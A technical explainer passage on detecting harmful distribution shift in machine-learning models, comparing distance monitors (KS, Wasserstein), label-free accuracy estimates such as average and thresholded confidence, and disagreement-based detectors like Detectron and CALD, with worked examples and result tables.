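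Error increased only in the case with the smallest distance, where it rose three times as much on Chronos-2 as on TimesFM. That difference is uncertain. When Bishi and colleagues resampled the days, the 95% intervals for the increase were 13% to 45% on Chronos-2 and −2% to 20% on TimesFM. In the other eight cases, the changes in error on the two forecasters differed by at most about 7 percentage points.

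Across the nine cases, the rank correlation between W1 and the change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). The KS statistic and the difference in means also correlated negatively with the change in error. Nine cases are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they don't support the usual assumption that larger distances mean larger losses of accuracy.

The negative correlation arises partly because off-peak traffic is lighter and easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured error relative to a simple historical average, the correlation was 0.02. The choice of measure can also affect whether a shift counts as harmful. For example, Chronos-2's relative error on LargeST-SD rose by 63% in off-peak hours.

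The forecasters' design explains why a large distance can be harmless. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean *m* of the recent readings, divides by their standard deviation *s*, makes its forecast, and reverses both steps:

$$f(x)=s\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)+m.$$

If every reading rises by *b*, then *m* rises by *b* and the input to *g* doesn't change. The forecast and the traffic both rise by *b*, so the error stays the same. But W1 equals |*b*|, which can be arbitrarily large. Scaling the readings by a positive factor scales the forecast by the same factor and leaves the relative error unchanged. TimesFM has the same property.

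A network that normalises with fixed averages from its training data doesn't have this protection. Bishi and colleagues modified Graph WaveNet, a traffic-forecasting network, to use the same kind of normalisation as Chronos-2. With training only on weekdays, the change narrowed the gap between weekday and weekend error from 43% to 26% in one run. The same shift therefore caused a smaller relative loss of accuracy after a single design change. But the modified network was less accurate on weekends, with an average error of 27.9 vehicles over three runs, compared with 24.7 for the original.

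These results cover only one kind of data, two forecasters, and monitors that track raw readings rather than scores. Bishi and colleagues also cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and forecasting loss across separate datasets. The distance may therefore be a better guide to loss when a forecaster moves to a different dataset than when the data changes within one deployment.

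### Estimating accuracy from the scores

If distance is a poor guide to loss of accuracy, a team might estimate accuracy directly. The simplest method, average confidence, takes the mean top probability as the estimated accuracy. If a network's top probabilities average 0.9, its estimated accuracy is 90%. This estimate is correct if the network is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9.

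Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, analyse average confidence through the Wasserstein distance. Treat each prediction as a vector of class probabilities and each label as a vector with probability 1 on a single class. Let the cost of moving a prediction to a label be 1 minus the probability that the network gave to that label. The nearest label is always the predicted one, at a cost of 1 minus the top probability. Pairing every prediction with its own predicted label is therefore the cheapest possible arrangement, and

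$$W_1(\text{predictions},\ \text{predicted labels})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-\max_k f_k(x_i)\big),$$

which is the error rate implied by average confidence. Moving the same predictions to any other mix of labels, including the true one, costs at least as much. Average confidence thus gives the smallest error that any mix of labels could imply, and it can't reveal a network that has started to favour one class.

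Suppose a radar network receives four echoes, two from real targets and two from waves, and classifies all four as targets, each with a probability of 0.9. Its average confidence implies an error rate of 10%, but the true rate is 50%. Zang and colleagues propose estimating the error from the distance between the predictions and the mix of labels in the training data instead. If that mix is half targets and half waves, moving two predictions to "target" changes each by 0.1 and moving the other two to "wave" changes each by 0.9. The average change is 0.5, which matches the true error rate.

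This repair assumes that the mix of classes hasn't changed. If 90% of the new echoes are targets and a perfect network classifies every echo correctly with full confidence, the repair still gives an estimated error rate of 40%. Average confidence can also overestimate error, when a network is right more often than its probabilities imply. But networks tend to be overconfident under a shift, so average confidence usually underestimates error.

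Average Thresholded Confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, depends less on the exact probabilities. It sets a threshold *t* so that the share of labelled validation inputs with confidence scores below *t* equals the network's error rate on those inputs. The estimated error on new data is the share of new inputs that score below *t*. If the validation error is 10% and 25% of new inputs score below *t*, the estimated loss of accuracy is 15 points. The method assumes that low scores indicate errors as reliably on new data as on the validation data.

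Neither estimate can exceed a distance that a monitor of the top probability already computes. If *F* and *G* are the cumulative curves of the validation and new scores, the thresholded method's estimated loss is *G*(*t*) − *F*(*t*). This is the gap between the curves at *t*, so it can't exceed the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between them. The loss implied by average confidence is the difference between the two mean scores, which can't exceed W1. When the score distribution doesn't change, as with the new strain of pneumonia, both estimates are zero.

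### Forcing a network to disagree with itself

Disagreement tests use information that the scores don't contain. Detectron, an earlier method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, trains a small group of networks to agree with the deployed network on known data and disagree with it on a new batch. Disagreeing is difficult on normal inputs because the known data constrain the new networks' predictions. If the new networks disagree easily, the known data provide little support for the deployed network's predictions on that batch.

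Nguyen and colleagues adapted this idea to TabPFN and TabICL, two networks that read a labelled table as part of their input and classify new rows without any training. Their detector, CALD, works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled normal rows, called the anchor.
2. Take a new batch of 128 rows and record the network's predictions.
3. Adjust the network's final layers for 50 steps, rewarding correct answers on the anchor and changed answers on the batch.
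4. Measure the remaining loss on the anchor. On a normal batch the two goals conflict, so this loss stays high. On a shifted batch they conflict less, and it falls.
5. Raise an alarm if the loss is below the 5th percentile of the losses from 50 normal batches.

They tested CALD on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. The main results classify each shift by a single accuracy drop, not by a separate one for each network. Averaging the reported rates over the shifts gives:

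| Monitor | Alarm rate, harmful shifts | Silence rate, harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Top probability | 95% | 45% |
| Black-box shift detection on softmax outputs | 88% | 47% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

On average, CALD raised somewhat fewer alarms on TabICL than a monitor of the top probability and detected harmful shifts equally often. On TabPFN, it was no better than black-box shift detection. The two networks differed even more on individual datasets. On images of tissue from different hospitals, CALD detected the shift 100% of the time on TabICL and 19% on TabPFN. On census data about income, it correctly raised no alarm 42% of the time on TabICL and 98% on TabPFN. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the final layers matter, because TabICL's are roughly ten times larger and give CALD more room to adjust.

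The shifts classed as "harmless" vary widely in their effect on accuracy. One raised accuracy by 9.4 points, and CALD correctly raised no alarm on it, while most of the simpler monitors always did. Two others lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, so an alarm on them is hardly a mistake.

CALD's false-alarm rate on unshifted batches carries over between networks, provided the batches are exchangeable and the team fixes all settings in advance. With 50 calibration batches and a target of 5%, the false-alarm rate is at most about 7%. The results above don't meet the second condition, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate using data with known shifts. They report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

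None of these methods moves to a new network without some work:

| Method | What to redo for a new network | What it assumes about a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Check calibration on labelled data | Probabilities stay calibrated |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | Validation error and *t*, from labelled data | Low scores track errors as before |
| Distance to training labels | Score the new inputs | The mix of classes stays the same |
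| Detectron | Train a new group of networks | Disagreement is easier where the network errs |
| CALD | 50 rounds of adjustment on normal batches, with a labelled anchor | Harmful shifts reduce the conflict with the anchor |
| KS or W1 monitor | Score the reference set again and check the threshold | Nothing about labels |

### The case for plain distances

The last row of the table gives the main reason to use an ordinary distance monitor. The monitor does not estimate accuracy, so it needs no assumption about how labels relate to inputs. Its alarm also warns a team that calibration measured on old data may no longer hold. Average confidence gives no such warning, because its estimate looks equally plausible whether or not the probabilities are still calibrated.

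A distance monitor can also respond before a team could measure the drop in accuracy. Suppose a sudden shift lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%. Even if labels arrived instantly, the team would need about 150 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the same shift produces a KS statistic of 0.5, a monitor with a window and reference set of 100 inputs each reaches its threshold after about 38 inputs.

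After an alarm, the team can label a sample of recent inputs to find out whether the shift is harmful. With 150 labels, the team can estimate an accuracy near 90% to within about 5 points. The same labels work for every network that receives the traffic, so a team that runs its old and new networks side by side can measure the loss of accuracy on both.
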